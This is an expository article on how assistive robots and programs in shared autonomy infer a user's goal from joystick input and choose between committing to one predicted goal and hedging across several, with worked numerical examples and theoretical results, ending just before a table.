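# Committing to One Predicted Goal or Hedging Across Several in Assistive Agents

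## How an assistant guesses a goal and acts on the guess

An assistive agent is a robot or program that helps a person reach a goal without being told what the goal is. For example, a person might use a joystick to steer a robot arm that holds a fork over a plate with three bites of food. The arm's software has the position of every bite, so it could do much of the steering, but it hasn't been told which bite the person wants. It can wait until the joystick makes that obvious, head for the likeliest bite, or look for movements that bring the fork closer to several bites at once.

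Engineers have built all of these, mostly for robot arms, and most of the direct comparisons date from 2015 to 2018, with a few newer trials in 2025 and 2026. This arrangement is called shared autonomy, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, define as a person and an automated system jointly operating a device. People need the help because a joystick typically has three axes and an arm has six or more directions of movement, so they must keep switching which part of the motion the stick controls. Asking the person to name the bite would identify the goal, but Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, warn that requiring explicit commands can make the collaboration less effective and add mental load, so the assistant infers the goal from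 the steering instead.

### Turning joystick inputs into a belief

Each bite is a goal hypothesis, one of the goals the person may have. The assistant's belief is the probabilities it gives to those hypotheses, which it updates after every input using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have made this input, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

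Suppose there are only two bites, A and B, and the assistant starts by giving each a 0.50 share of the probability. A person who wants A pushes the stick left with probability 0.7, and a person who wants B does so with probability 0.3. If the person pushes left, A's share becomes 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35 and B's becomes 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15, which rescale to 0.70 and 0.30. A second push left raises A to 0.84, and a push right would then bring it back to 0.70. A push straight ahead is equally likely under both goals, so it multiplies both shares by the same number and changes nothing, however many times the person repeats it.

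The 0.7 has to come from somewhere. It comes from a model of the person as noisily rational: people usually choose inputs that serve their goal, and the worse an input serves it, the less often they choose it. In symbols,

P(input | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the input for that goal),

where β sets how reliably the person picks the cheap option. If pushing left costs 0 for someone who wants A and pushing right costs 1, then β of about 0.85 yields the 0.7 above. Raise β to 2 and it becomes 0.88, so one push counts for much more. At β = 0 the person steers at random and the assistant learns nothing.

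Studies define the cost differently. Farhadi and colleagues use a weighted sum of how far the push points away from the goal (weight 0.7) and how far its strength is from the ideal (weight 0.3). Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, score how well the push aligns with what the robot itself would do for that goal. Jain and Argall fitted β to pilot data, which seems more careful when impairments or unfamiliar controls make users' steering erratic.

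The same idea works on a whole path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, score each goal by the detour it implies, which is the length of the path so far, plus the best remaining path to that goal, minus the best path from the start. Suppose the fork has travelled 30 cm. Bite A was 45 cm away at the start and is now 20 cm away, so its detour is 30 + 20 − 45 = 5 cm. Bite B was 50 cm away and is now 40 cm away, so its detour is 20 cm. If probability falls by a factor of e for every 10 cm of detour, A has a probability of 0.82.

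*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* recounts that an early Bayesian version of the rational model failed to match human judgements of other people's goals, while versions that allowed for subgoals or for changes of goal did match them. Jain and Argall built changes of goal into their robot by assuming a 10% chance, at every step, that the person has switched. With two goals, a belief of 0.84 then drops to 0.78 before the next input arrives. Because the assistant never becomes completely certain, it can still change course. Fu and colleagues get a similar effect more simply, by capping every probability at 0.95.

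Software that infers a person's goal from the path of a robot arm can be misled by the robot's own help. If it favors goal A, it will push the arm toward A and then count that motion as evidence that the person wants A. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) point out this feedback loop in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* and avoid it by updating the goal estimate only from the person's joystick input.

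An incomplete list of goals can also mislead the assistant. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if the person is reaching for an unlisted cup beyond bite A, the assistant's belief in A still rises. Most systems assume the list is complete. Fu and colleagues have a language model propose new goals as the scene changes, and their robot withholds help when the person's input points away from the help it would give for every listed goal.

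### What the assistant does with the belief

The best-guess goal, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) goal, is the one with the highest probability. Most designs use it, and most of those are forms of predict-then-act, in which the assistant picks one goal, usually once its confidence is high enough, and helps only toward that goal.

The simplest kind of assistant takes over once its confidence in a predicted goal reaches a threshold. Dragan and Srinivasa describe an early system of this kind, in which the robot finished the grasp by itself once the hand came close to the object. The design is still in use in CASPER, a 2025 system described by Fu and colleagues. A vision-language model (software that interprets images and text together) infers which object the person means to handle and how, and once the system has confirmed that intent, the robot carries out the whole skill alone.

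Blending replaces the switch with a dial. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, set it out as a general framework, in which the arm executes

(1 − α) × the person's command + α × the robot's command,

and they proposed that α should depend on confidence in the prediction. If the person pushes left at 4 cm per second, the robot's command is 4 cm per second forward and α is 0.25, the arm moves 3 cm per second left and 1 forward. Takeover is then a special case, as *Natural Gradient Shared Control (2020)* notes: α jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, still describe the typical system as goal inference, a robot command and a blend of the two commands. What blending leaves alone is the target. The dial changes how hard the robot pulls, and in the standard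 version it pulls toward a single goal.

Confidence itself has several definitions, and they can disagree. In their first tests Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, used distance:

conf = max(0, 1 − d/D),

with d the distance to the nearest target and D a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. With D at one metre, a hand 40 cm from the target gives 0.6. Jain and Argall instead took the gap between the two highest probabilities in the belief. Their robot gives no help while the gap is below 0.30, and α never rises above 0.70. Others also hold something back for the person. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, stop at 0.8, and Fu and colleagues set α to a mere 0.1 once the belief in one goal passes 0.8, so that the person can always override the robot.

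An assistant can also act on its best guess from the start, with no threshold at all. This is the far end of what Dragan and Srinivasa call aggressive assistance, where α is large even when confidence in the prediction is low. Such a design can still correct itself. *I've Changed My Mind (2025)* gives the example of a guide robot that walks a pedestrian toward the currently most probable destination and treats a contrary turn as a change of goal. (The robot also tries to lead the pedestrian past junctions where the choice of street rules out most of the other destinations.)

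A hedging assistant chooses actions by their value across all the possible goals, weighted by its belief in each. The main method, expected-cost assistance, takes the action with the lowest average remaining cost. Javdani and colleagues argue that this lets the assistant help even when it has low confidence in every goal. How well this works depends on where the arm is. If two bites of food lie ahead of the fork, moving forward helps with both. If the fork is exactly between them, no movement helps with both, and the person's next input has to break the tie. Farhadi and colleagues' system, BRACE, is somewhere between committing and hedging because it takes in the whole belief but uses it to set the blending weight.

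The designs behave differently in the two-bite example. Both bites lie ahead of the fork, the takeover threshold is 0.8, and the blending weight follows Jain and Argall's gap rule.

| Design | Belief in A: 0.50 | After one push left: 0.70 | After two: 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, then takeover | Person steers alone | Person steers alone | Robot drives to A |
| Blending | Person steers alone (gap 0) | Some pull toward A (gap 0.40) | Stronger pull toward A (gap 0.69) |
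| Best guess from the start | Robot drives to A or B, however it breaks ties | Robot drives to A | Robot drives to A |
| Hedging | Robot moves forward, toward both | Forward, leaning toward A | Mostly toward A |

### The two ways predict-then-act goes wrong

An assistant that helps toward one goal can help toward the wrong one. Acting for one goal before the evidence justifies ruling out the others is called premature commitment. Jain and Argall argue that such help can be worse than none, because the person then has to fight the robot as well as steer it. If the assistant instead waits until the goal is obvious, the person has already done most of the work. Javdani and colleagues add that when many objects are close together, it can be impossible to predict a single goal, so an assistant that waits until it is confident enough in one goal may never help.

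Raising the threshold for committing makes the assistant choose the wrong goal less often but wait longer before it commits. In the two-bite example, the model expects seven in ten pushes to go toward the bite the person wants. If the person does steer that way, an assistant that commits at 0.8 needs a lead of two pushes in one direction, which takes 3.4 pushes on average, and it picks the wrong bite about 16% of the time. At a threshold of 0.95, it needs a lead of four. Errors fall to about 3%, but the average wait grows to more than nine pushes. These figures only illustrate the trade-off and may not match any particular robot, because real steering is messier and an assistant can recover from a wrong belief if a takeover has not yet locked it in.

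The wait is longer when the possible targets are close together and far from the fork. If two bites are 5 cm apart and the fork is 40 cm from the plate, the directions to them differ by only about 7 degrees, so even a perfectly aimed push is weak evidence of which one the user wants. With Farhadi and colleagues' angle weight and β = 2, the first such push raises the belief in the intended bite from 0.50 to 0.54, and it takes eight to reach 0.8. From 10 cm away, three are enough. The evidence is weakest early in the reach, when help could save the most effort.

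The distance formula alone can produce both faults. With D at 20 cm, a fork 25 cm from the plate gets no help. With D at one metre, a fork 10 cm from bite A and 12 cm from bite B gives a confidence of 0.9 in A, although there is little evidence favouring A over B. The formula measures only how near the closest target is, not how well the inputs distinguish that target from its neighbours. Dragan and Srinivasa deliberately used this weakness in a 2012 test. They told participants to reach for the farther of two objects, and in the "wrong" condition the robot's command led toward the closer one.

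In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) doubt that tuning by hand can escape the trade-off between timid and aggressive assistance. They write that a rule that avoids both extremes is hard to define, partly because the confidence estimate it uses is noisy. Hedging tries to avoid the trade-off when the goals share a useful next step, but it has less to offer when they do not.

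### What the experiments measure

Most studies measure how long the task takes and how much input the person gives. Fu and colleagues separate total time from control time, the part of the trial when the person is working the joystick or its buttons, because a robot may save the person effort without finishing any sooner. Jain and Argall also measured how often people had to switch control modes and how long into a reach the help began, which directly measures the second fault.

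Counting right guesses is not enough to evaluate an assistant, because one that stays unsure until the last moment is rarely wrong but hardly useful. Jain and Argall therefore recorded separately the share of time their software was confident and right, confident and wrong, or uncertain. They also used log-loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true goal. The penalty is 0.17 when the software gives the right bite a probability of 0.84, 0.69 when it is evenly split between two bites and gives each a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 when it gives the right bite a probability of 0.05.

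Recovery cost is the extra time, input or undoing that follows help toward a wrong goal. It is often included in the total time without being reported separately, though its cause is sometimes visible. For example, participants in Fu and colleagues' study had to keep overriding CASPER until it inferred the right task.

Ratings come from questionnaires and from asking people which system they would choose. A faster system does not always get better ratings. In Javdani and colleagues' study, users worked faster and with less input when the assistant hedged, but they gave it mixed reviews, citing a trade-off between speed and control.

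## Choosing actions that help under several goals

Expected-cost assistance, the main hedging method, must assign a cost to each movement before it can average over its belief about the user's goal. Javdani and colleagues described how to do this for robot arms in 2015. An example with two cups on a grid shows most of how the method behaves.

### Two cups

Suppose a robot hand is on a grid with two cups. Both cups are ten squares ahead of the hand, with cup A three squares to the left and cup B three to the right. The hand moves one square at a time, forward, back, left or right, and each move costs 1. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to the user wanting cup A.

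The cost-to-go, V_g, is the total cost of the best route from the hand's current position to goal g. At the start it is 13 for both cups. Q_g is the cost of a particular move plus the cost-to-go for g from where that move leaves the hand. Moving forward costs 1 and leaves the hand 12 moves from either cup, so Q is 13 under both goals. Moving left also has a Q of 13 if the person wants A, but if they want B, it leaves the hand 14 moves away and Q is 15.

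| Move | Cost if the goal is A | Cost if the goal is B | Average (0.6 A, 0.4 B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 13 | 13 | 13.0 |
| Left | 13 | 15 | 13.8 |
| Right | 15 | 13 | 14.2 |

The assistant moves forward. It would do the same even if it were 90% or 99% sure which cup the person wants, because moving forward has a cost of 13 for either cup, while moving sideways has a cost of 15 if it is the wrong way.

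A best-guess planner uses only the column for A, where forward and left tie at 13 moves. If it happens to go left three times and the person wants B, the hand is then 16 moves from B, for a total of 19 moves instead of 13. The six extra moves are three going left and three coming back. Going forward would have avoided this risk without lengthening the path to A, but the planner didn't use the column for B, which is the only one that separates the two moves.

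The grid overstates the benefit of hedging, because going forward first adds nothing to the route. A real arm can move diagonally, and the straight line to either cup is only 10.4 squares long. If the goal becomes clear when the hand is halfway there, going up the middle averages 10.8 squares, against 11.0 for heading straight at A and correcting if necessary. If the goal becomes clear only when the hand is level with the cups, the middle route takes 13 squares and heading for A averages 12.8. So the middle route is shorter on average only if the person's steering reveals the goal early enough, and in this layout the gain is small.

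### The hidden-goal problem behind the rule

In symbols, the assistant picks the action a with the lowest value of

Q(b, u, a) = Σ_g b(g) × Q_g(x, u, a),

where x is the state of the world (here, the position of the hand), u is the person's latest input and b(g) is the belief in goal g. The person acts first, and the robot sees u before it chooses a.

This rule approximates the solution to a harder problem. Javdani and colleagues model assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot knows where everything is, and the only hidden part is the person's goal, which they assume never changes. Each step adds a penalty, and the robot chooses actions to minimize the expected total.

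Solving that exactly means finding a policy, which is a rule that gives a movement for every position and every belief the assistant might ever hold. The lowest achievable cost is

V*(b) = min over policies of Σ_g b(g) × (cost of the policy if the goal is g).

Because the minimum is on the outside, a single policy has to do as well as possible across all the goals and account for everything the person's future inputs might reveal. Computing that policy is intractable for an arm that moves continuously. In *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, Javdani (2017) noted that even the approximate solvers of the time took several seconds to choose one action, which would make a joystick feel unresponsive.

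Hindsight optimization, also called QMDP, swaps the minimum and the average:

V_HS(b) = Σ_g b(g) × V_g(x).

The assistant finds the best plan for each goal as if the person had announced it, then averages the costs of those plans. Finding the best route to one known cup is easy. This method assumes that the goal will become known right after the next movement, so only that movement has to serve every goal. The assistant repeats this assumption at every step, so it hedges throughout the reach even though each calculation hedges over only one movement.

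The estimate never exceeds the true cost, because knowing the goal early can never raise the cost. With the hand at (0,10), level with both cups and three moves from each, the estimate is 3. If the person let go of the joystick there and the hand had to try A first, then cross to B if A was wrong, the average would be 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. The true cost falls between these two figures, depending on how quickly the person's inputs reveal the goal. Javdani and colleagues defend the optimistic estimate by arguing that someone holding a joystick keeps supplying evidence, though the method never chooses actions to gather it.

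### Making it fast enough for a joystick

After the swap, Q_g still has to be computed, and it depends on what the person will do for the rest of the reach. Javdani describes four ways to handle this. The most faithful method simulates the rest of the reach many times, sampling the person's likely inputs and computing the robot's response to each. The second takes less computation because it follows only the most likely input at each step, but it still needs a simulation for every goal and fails if the prediction is poor. The third assumes the person finishes the task alone, and the fourth assumes the person lets go and the robot finishes it.

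Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, used the last of these, which they call "robot takes over". It turns Q_g into a formula. They charge a constant cost α while the hand is farther than a distance δ from the target, and inside δ they let the cost shrink in proportion to the distance d. For a hand moving at unit speed, adding this up along a straight line gives

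V = α(d − δ/2) when d is greater than δ, and V = αd²/(2δ) when it is not.

With α = 1 and δ = 4 cm, the cost-to-go is 18 for a bite of food 20 cm away and 0.5 for one 2 cm away. The robot moves in the direction in which the average cost falls fastest, without trying out every possible movement, and it repeats the calculation 50 times a second.

The shape of the formula also determines how the help feels. The pull is constant far from the target and fades to zero within δ of it, so the person makes the final alignment. Javdani and colleagues chose this shape because they had seen people move quickly when far away and slow down to line up.

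The system makes contradictory assumptions about the person. It infers the goal as if the person were steering without a robot, but plans as if the person had stopped steering. Neither assumption is true, but each removes the need to model how the person and robot adapt to each other. Javdani acknowledges the drawback that a robot able to predict the person's reliance on its help might take a route that is awkward for a person but easy for a machine, while this planner does not favor such routes.

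Many goals can also be reached in several ways. In one example, a ball has 16 possible grasps. The method sets the ball's cost-to-go to the lowest among its grasps, and averages only across goals. It does this because any grasp will do, so the robot can pick the easiest, but only the person can say which object they want.

The 2015 version also penalizes departing from the person's command, by the square of the difference. When the costs are linear, the best action under that penalty is the person's command plus the robot's help. In the earlier example, blending cut the person's leftward push from 4 cm per second to 3, but with this penalty, the arm would keep all 4 and add the robot's forward motion.

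### When the goals pull apart

A figure in Javdani and colleagues' 2015 paper plots the strength of the help against confidence for two goals and two positions of the hand. Confidence is the gap between the two goals' probabilities, as in Jain and Argall's rule. When the hand is directly between the goals, help rises in a straight line from zero at zero confidence. When both goals lie ahead, help is well above zero even at zero confidence.

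The two-cup example reproduces the figure. Far from the targets, the robot's help is the sum of two pulls on the hand, one straight toward each cup, with a strength equal to that cup's probability. At (0,0) both pulls point mostly forward and reinforce each other. At (0,10) they point in opposite directions, so the strength of the help is the difference between the probabilities. The table gives this strength as a share of its maximum.

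| Position of the hand | Belief in A 0.50 | Belief in A 0.60 | Belief in A 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| (0,6) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| (0,9) | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| (0,10) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The help fades as the hand draws level with the cups because reaching each cup then requires a different movement, not because a designer set a threshold. At that point, the person's next push also gives the most information about which cup they want.

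Without input from the person, a hedging assistant ends up acting much like a best-guess one, only more slowly. In the bottom row, at a belief of 0.6, the hand still drifts toward A at a fifth of full strength. The 2017 paper confirms that without input the robot moves to the position with the lowest average cost. With straight-line costs and two goals, that position is at or near the likelier goal, however small its lead. In this formula the pull of A weakens within δ of the cup, so at 0.6 the hand settles two-thirds of δ short of it.

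Squared distance gives a different result. Hauser's 2013 system, which Javdani and colleagues cite as the forerunner of theirs, minimized the expected squared distance and assumed that no more information would arrive. Expected squared distance is lowest at the average position of the goals, so at an even belief the hand moves to the empty spot between the cups and stops there. That spot is a good place to wait, but it isn't where the user wants the hand to end up.

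A recent controller has the same property. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, built it for an arm that picks items out of a tote, with the goal inferred from joystick and gaze. It minimizes

H × (distance from the person's commanded position)² + (1 − H) × Σ_g b(g) × (distance from goal g)²,

where H is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty scaled to be 1 when all the goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. With the equal weights that Genua and colleagues used, and setting aside speed limits and obstacles, the best position is H parts the person's commanded position and 1 − H parts the average goal position.

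This controller averages over the goals but also holds back when it is unsure, which undoes some of the benefit of averaging. With two cups and an even belief, H is 1 and the hand gets no help, even at (0,0), where moving forward serves both. When the belief in one cup is 0.6, H is still 0.97. The controller helps more with the six goals of the real experiment. Once the belief has narrowed to an even split between two of the six, H falls to 0.39 and the controller pulls fairly hard toward the point between those two. Twenty participants retrieved items at least 61% faster with it than with two other controllers. Both of those set their help by distance to the items, so the result is little evidence that averaging over goals caused the speedup.

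Farhadi and colleagues prove that the best amount of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, provided that extra help does more for the person's true goal than for the average goal. This condition holds for the two cups at (0,10) but fails at (0,0), where a push forward helps equally whether the person wants A or B. The proof does not cover this second position in the 2015 figure, so the two results are compatible.

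### Shared steps in longer tasks

The possible goals of a reach share only a direction, but those of a longer task can share whole subtasks. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) applies the same rule to a grid world in which a person wants one of four gems, many of them behind locked doors, and an assistant can fetch keys or open doors. For each action the assistant could take, the program multiplies the cost under each possible goal and plan by the probability of that goal and plan, then adds the results. The assistant takes the action with the lowest total.

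In one of their problems, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so the assistant opens that one without having to settle which gem the person wants. Across the 30 problems in this world, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, yet 97% of the help it chose was the best available. Some of that gap must come from problems like this one, where the assistant can choose the right help without being certain of the goal.

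An assistant can go further and ignore the probabilities. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), McMahan, Peng and colleagues let the software override a person only when its action is better than theirs under every possible goal. For the two cups, it would correct a person who pulled the hand backward but leave alone anyone who pushed left or right, since either cup could be the goal. The software gives up many chances to help so that it never has to guess the goal. The rule was tested with eight people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a rocket to one of several landing zones. Players landed in the right zone 14% of the time alone, 68% with a copilot that adjusted every input, and 92% with one that stepped in only under the strict rule. The game suits the rule unusually well, because avoiding a crash helps the player reach any of the landing zones.

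*AvE* (2020) describes an assistant that works without a list of goals. It is rewarded for increasing the person's ability to reach a wide range of future states, which should make their goal easier to reach, whatever it is. McMahan and colleagues point out that such an assistant typically does worse than one that infers the goal, because it never works toward the goal directly.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

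The shared steps run out when the hand reaches (0,10). The cups are now three moves away in opposite directions, and the assistant can go left, go right or wait. Suppose waiting a step costs 1, like a move, and the goal will be known after that step, as hindsight optimization assumes. Waiting then costs 4 in total, one for the step and three to reach the right cup. Going left costs 3 if the person wants A. If they want B it costs 5, plus c, the extra price of undoing a wrong move. With p as the belief in A, going left is better when

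3p + (5 + c)(1 − p) < 4, which is the same as p > (1 + c)/(2 + c).

If undoing a wrong move takes no extra work (c = 0), the assistant should go left once p, its belief that the person wants the left cup, passes 0.5. At c = 2 (perhaps having to put an object back), p must pass 0.75, and at c = 8 (perhaps mopping up a spilled drink), it must pass 0.9. If the person pushes toward the cup they want seven times in ten, a p of 0.6 rises above 0.75 after one push to the left and above 0.9 after three.

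Hedging helps when goals share early steps. Once the goals diverge, the assistant should wait longer to commit when an error would be harder to undo. A fixed threshold of 0.8 makes it wait too long before moves it could easily undo, and act too soon when a mistake is hard to undo, such as spilling a drink. Expected-cost assistance avoids both problems only if the designer includes the difficulty of undoing an error in the cost function. The 2017 cost function counts only distance. This did no harm in its grasping test because the person pressed a button to close the hand, which was the hardest step to undo.

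The thresholds also depend on how soon the person's goal becomes clear. If it takes three steps instead of one, waiting costs 3, and an assistant that goes left will already be at A. With a one-off undoing cost of 8, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.79. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) proposes a way to estimate this delay. The robot follows one shared plan until a "branching time" and has a separate plan for each goal after that. To find the branching time, it simulates how its belief would change if the person pursued each goal perfectly, and picks the first moment when it would be nearly certain of the goal in every case. That moment comes sooner when the goals require more distinct actions. Hindsight optimization is the case where the shared plan is one step long. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) extends the idea to several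 agents whose intentions become clear at different times, so the plan splits again each time the robot learns one.

The one-step assumption can be exactly right, but it can also go badly wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show both with a building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the first shape, and the robot gives that shape a probability of 0.25. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the second shape would do that half the time, so the probability rises only to 0.40. Averaged over the two shapes, the expected reward is 1.2 for a block on top and 0.8 for a block at the side, so the robot puts its block on top and finishes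 the wrong shape. When the starting probability is below one third, the person has no move that prevents this.

The robot averages correctly over its belief, but it misreads the person's move, and the move that follows can't be undone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person chose the block with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the second shape would then have put their block on top, where its meaning is unambiguous, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. As the person approaches perfect rationality, the robot's belief in the first shape approaches 1. They prove that if every goal has a signal like this and the person loses nothing by sending it, the goal becomes known after one step and the quick calculation gives the optimal result. They checked this by computation on the block game. Real builders may not choose their blocks this way,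 and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers doubted the approach for that reason. They argue that even then such a robot responds more readily to what the person does.

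## Theoretical guarantees and limits

Hindsight optimization replaces a hard planning problem with an easy one, so an assistant that uses it may help less than it could. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) works out how hard the exact problem is and how close a simple rule can come to ideal help. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) adds more practical rules and tests them with people.

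### Why the best help is hard to compute

Their model is the hidden-goal Markov decision process (MDP), the kind of model that Javdani and colleagues later used for robot arms. Only the person's goal is hidden from the assistant, which knows the starting probability of each goal and how a person with that goal would behave. The person and the assistant take turns acting and share the rewards and costs.

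Fern and Tadepalli prove that deciding whether any assistant can reach a given average reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if the only hidden information is one fact that never changes and every action has a predictable result. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them.

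The proof turns a logic problem into an assistance problem. In the statement "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not-x or not-y)", each bracket represents a possible goal. The person sets x by tossing a coin, the assistant sets y, and the reward is 1 if the person's bracket is true. Setting y to the opposite of x makes both brackets true, so the assistant can help perfectly without knowing the goal. In a longer formula, the person and the assistant take turns setting many variables, and the assistant can guarantee the reward only if it has replies that make every bracket true for all possible coin tosses. Deciding whether such replies exist is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

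In that proof, the person's moves reveal nothing useful about the goal until it is too late. Fern and Tadepalli called such cases pathological and then studied a narrower model in which people's actions reveal their goals.

### A simple rule with a guarantee

In the helper-action model, each action the person might take has a matching helper action, such as opening the door they are about to use. If the help suits the person's goal, they accept it and earn a bonus of 1. If it doesn't, they ignore it and carry on, losing only the bonus. If the assistant knew the goal, every offer would earn the bonus, so regret is the number of offers the person rejects.

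The rule keeps a list of the goals that the person's actions have not ruled out. For each helper action, it adds up the starting probabilities of the listed goals for which the person would accept that help, and it picks the action with the largest total:

choose the a that maximizes Σ P(g), summed over listed goals g that accept a.

The rule looks only one step ahead. It also treats each goal as either on the list or off it, so evidence too weak to change the list does not change the totals.

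Suppose a person is walking to room A, B or C, with starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The left door leads to A, and the right door leads to B and C, which each have a door of their own. A is the most likely goal, but the rule opens the right door because B and C have a combined probability of 0.60. If the person goes right, the rule opens B's door next. It makes one mistake if the goal is A or C and none if it is B, for an average of 0.65 mistakes. An assistant that always opened the door toward its best guess would open the left door first and average 0.85 mistakes.

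The guarantee relies on every rejection at least halving the total starting probability of the goals on the list. A rejection removes all the goals that would have accepted the help. If the removed goals had at least half the total, at most half remains. If they had less than half, the remaining goals must also have less than half, because they all fit what the person did instead, and the rule would have offered that action if the goals that fit it had half or more.

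After n rejections, then, the list holds at most 1/2ⁿ of the starting probability. The true goal is always on it, so its own probability P(g) is no more than 1/2ⁿ, and n is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over the goals gives

expected rejections ≤ Σ_g P(g) × log₂(1/P(g)),

which is the entropy of the starting probabilities, measured in bits. For the three rooms it is 1.56. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the person rejects at most nine offers, however long the task.

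Acting on the best guess has no such limit. Suppose a corridor has 100 rooms, all nearly equally likely but each slightly more likely than the next. The best guess is always the room the person is passing, so the assistant opens each door in turn, and someone heading for room 60 rejects 59 of them. The rule instead opens the way ahead, because more rooms lie there, and makes at most one mistake.

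The guarantee also holds when the starting probabilities are poorly known. If the assistant treats all goals as equally likely, the number of rejections still can't exceed log₂ of the number of goals. Fern and Tadepalli construct a case in which every assistant averages at least half that many rejections, so no rule could do much better in general. Fern and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal when only one action suits each goal at each point, as in the three-room example.

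All these results compare the assistant with one that knows the goal, assuming the person's behavior stays the same. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, uses a higher standard, the best pair of strategies for the person and the assistant together. It calls the shortfall from this standard "assistance regret" and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for people and assistants who interact repeatedly.

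Fern and colleagues tested assistants on 12 computer science graduate students in two games. In one, the player crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch an object, and the assistant could open one of four doors at each square. Two versions of the assistant cut the player's actions by 55% and 51% compared with the best route without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%, since the player always opened the first door. In the other game, players cooked one of eight recipes, and the assistants saved 64% and 54%. The version that saved 54% tended to wait until its belief strongly favored one recipe.

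The tests provide little evidence about the entropy bound because the assistants averaged costs over the belief, as expected-cost assistance does, instead of using the coarse rule. The tests also included no predict-then-act assistant for comparison.

### When wrong help costs more than a missed bonus

The helper-action model doesn't account for the harm that help can cause. If a robot pushes a person's hand toward the wrong cup, the hand has farther to travel to the right one, and the person can't simply ignore that. In the cooking game, Fern and colleagues did not let the assistant pour ingredients because pouring is irreversible.

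The bound fails if, in the three-room example, undoing a wrongly opened door adds 10 to the loss. The rule does not account for this penalty and opens the same doors as before, so its average loss is now 0.65 × 11 = 7.15, far above the bound of 1.56. An assistant that does nothing at the first door and then helps only if the person goes left has an average loss of 1.6.

A bound for this situation has to include the price of an error. *Beyond Accuracy* does this for planners that guess one goal and follow the best plan for it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proves that the expected extra cost at each step lies between

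P(wrong guess) × the lowest cost of a wrong guess, and
P(wrong guess) × the highest cost of a wrong guess.

If the guess is wrong 16% of the time and each wrong step adds a loss between 1 and 11, the average loss is between 0.16 and 1.76 per step. A planner that commits to one goal can get below the lower limit only by guessing better. A hedging assistant can sometimes avoid the loss without a better guess. In the two-cup example, moving forward from the start adds no loss whichever cup the person wants.

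Hedging also gives some protection against irreversible steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared expected-cost assistance with an assistant that samples one goal from its inferred probabilities and follows the plan for that goal. When the quickest plan for the most likely gem would have put another likely gem out of reach, expected-cost assistance kept both reachable, and the goal-sampling assistant was less safe. This protection depends on the inferred probabilities being accurate. In the one problem where they were badly off, expected-cost assistance failed, while the goal-sampling assistant sometimes gave the right help.

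The remaining option is to get more information first. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, note that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees assume that every error is recoverable. They prove that, in their setting, where some errors are irreversible, an algorithm that avoids catastrophe by asking for help also achieves sublinear regret, meaning its average regret per step shrinks toward zero. The result concerns learning agents in general and doesn't establish when an assistant should interrupt someone to ask about a goal.

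### When asking or waiting is better

Suppose a kitchen robot believes with probability 0.6 that a person is making an omelette and with probability 0.4 that they are making pancakes. Both need beaten eggs, so a hedging robot beats the eggs. The next ingredient is cheese for an omelette or flour for pancakes, and neither can be removed once added. Adding the right one saves the person 2 minutes, and adding the wrong one sets them back 10 because they have to start over.

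Adding cheese on the best guess loses an average of 2.8 minutes (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8). The goals have no shared step left, so a hedging robot can do no better than stop, which saves nothing more. If the robot asks, and the question takes the person half a minute, it saves 1.5 minutes. The robot could also wait, since the person may soon reveal the goal by reaching for the flour. If waiting uses up one of the two minutes the robot could have saved, asking is better unless the question takes more than a minute.

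The value of information is the average result with the answer minus the best average result without it. The table lists this value in minutes for a question that always gets a true answer, before subtracting the time spent asking.
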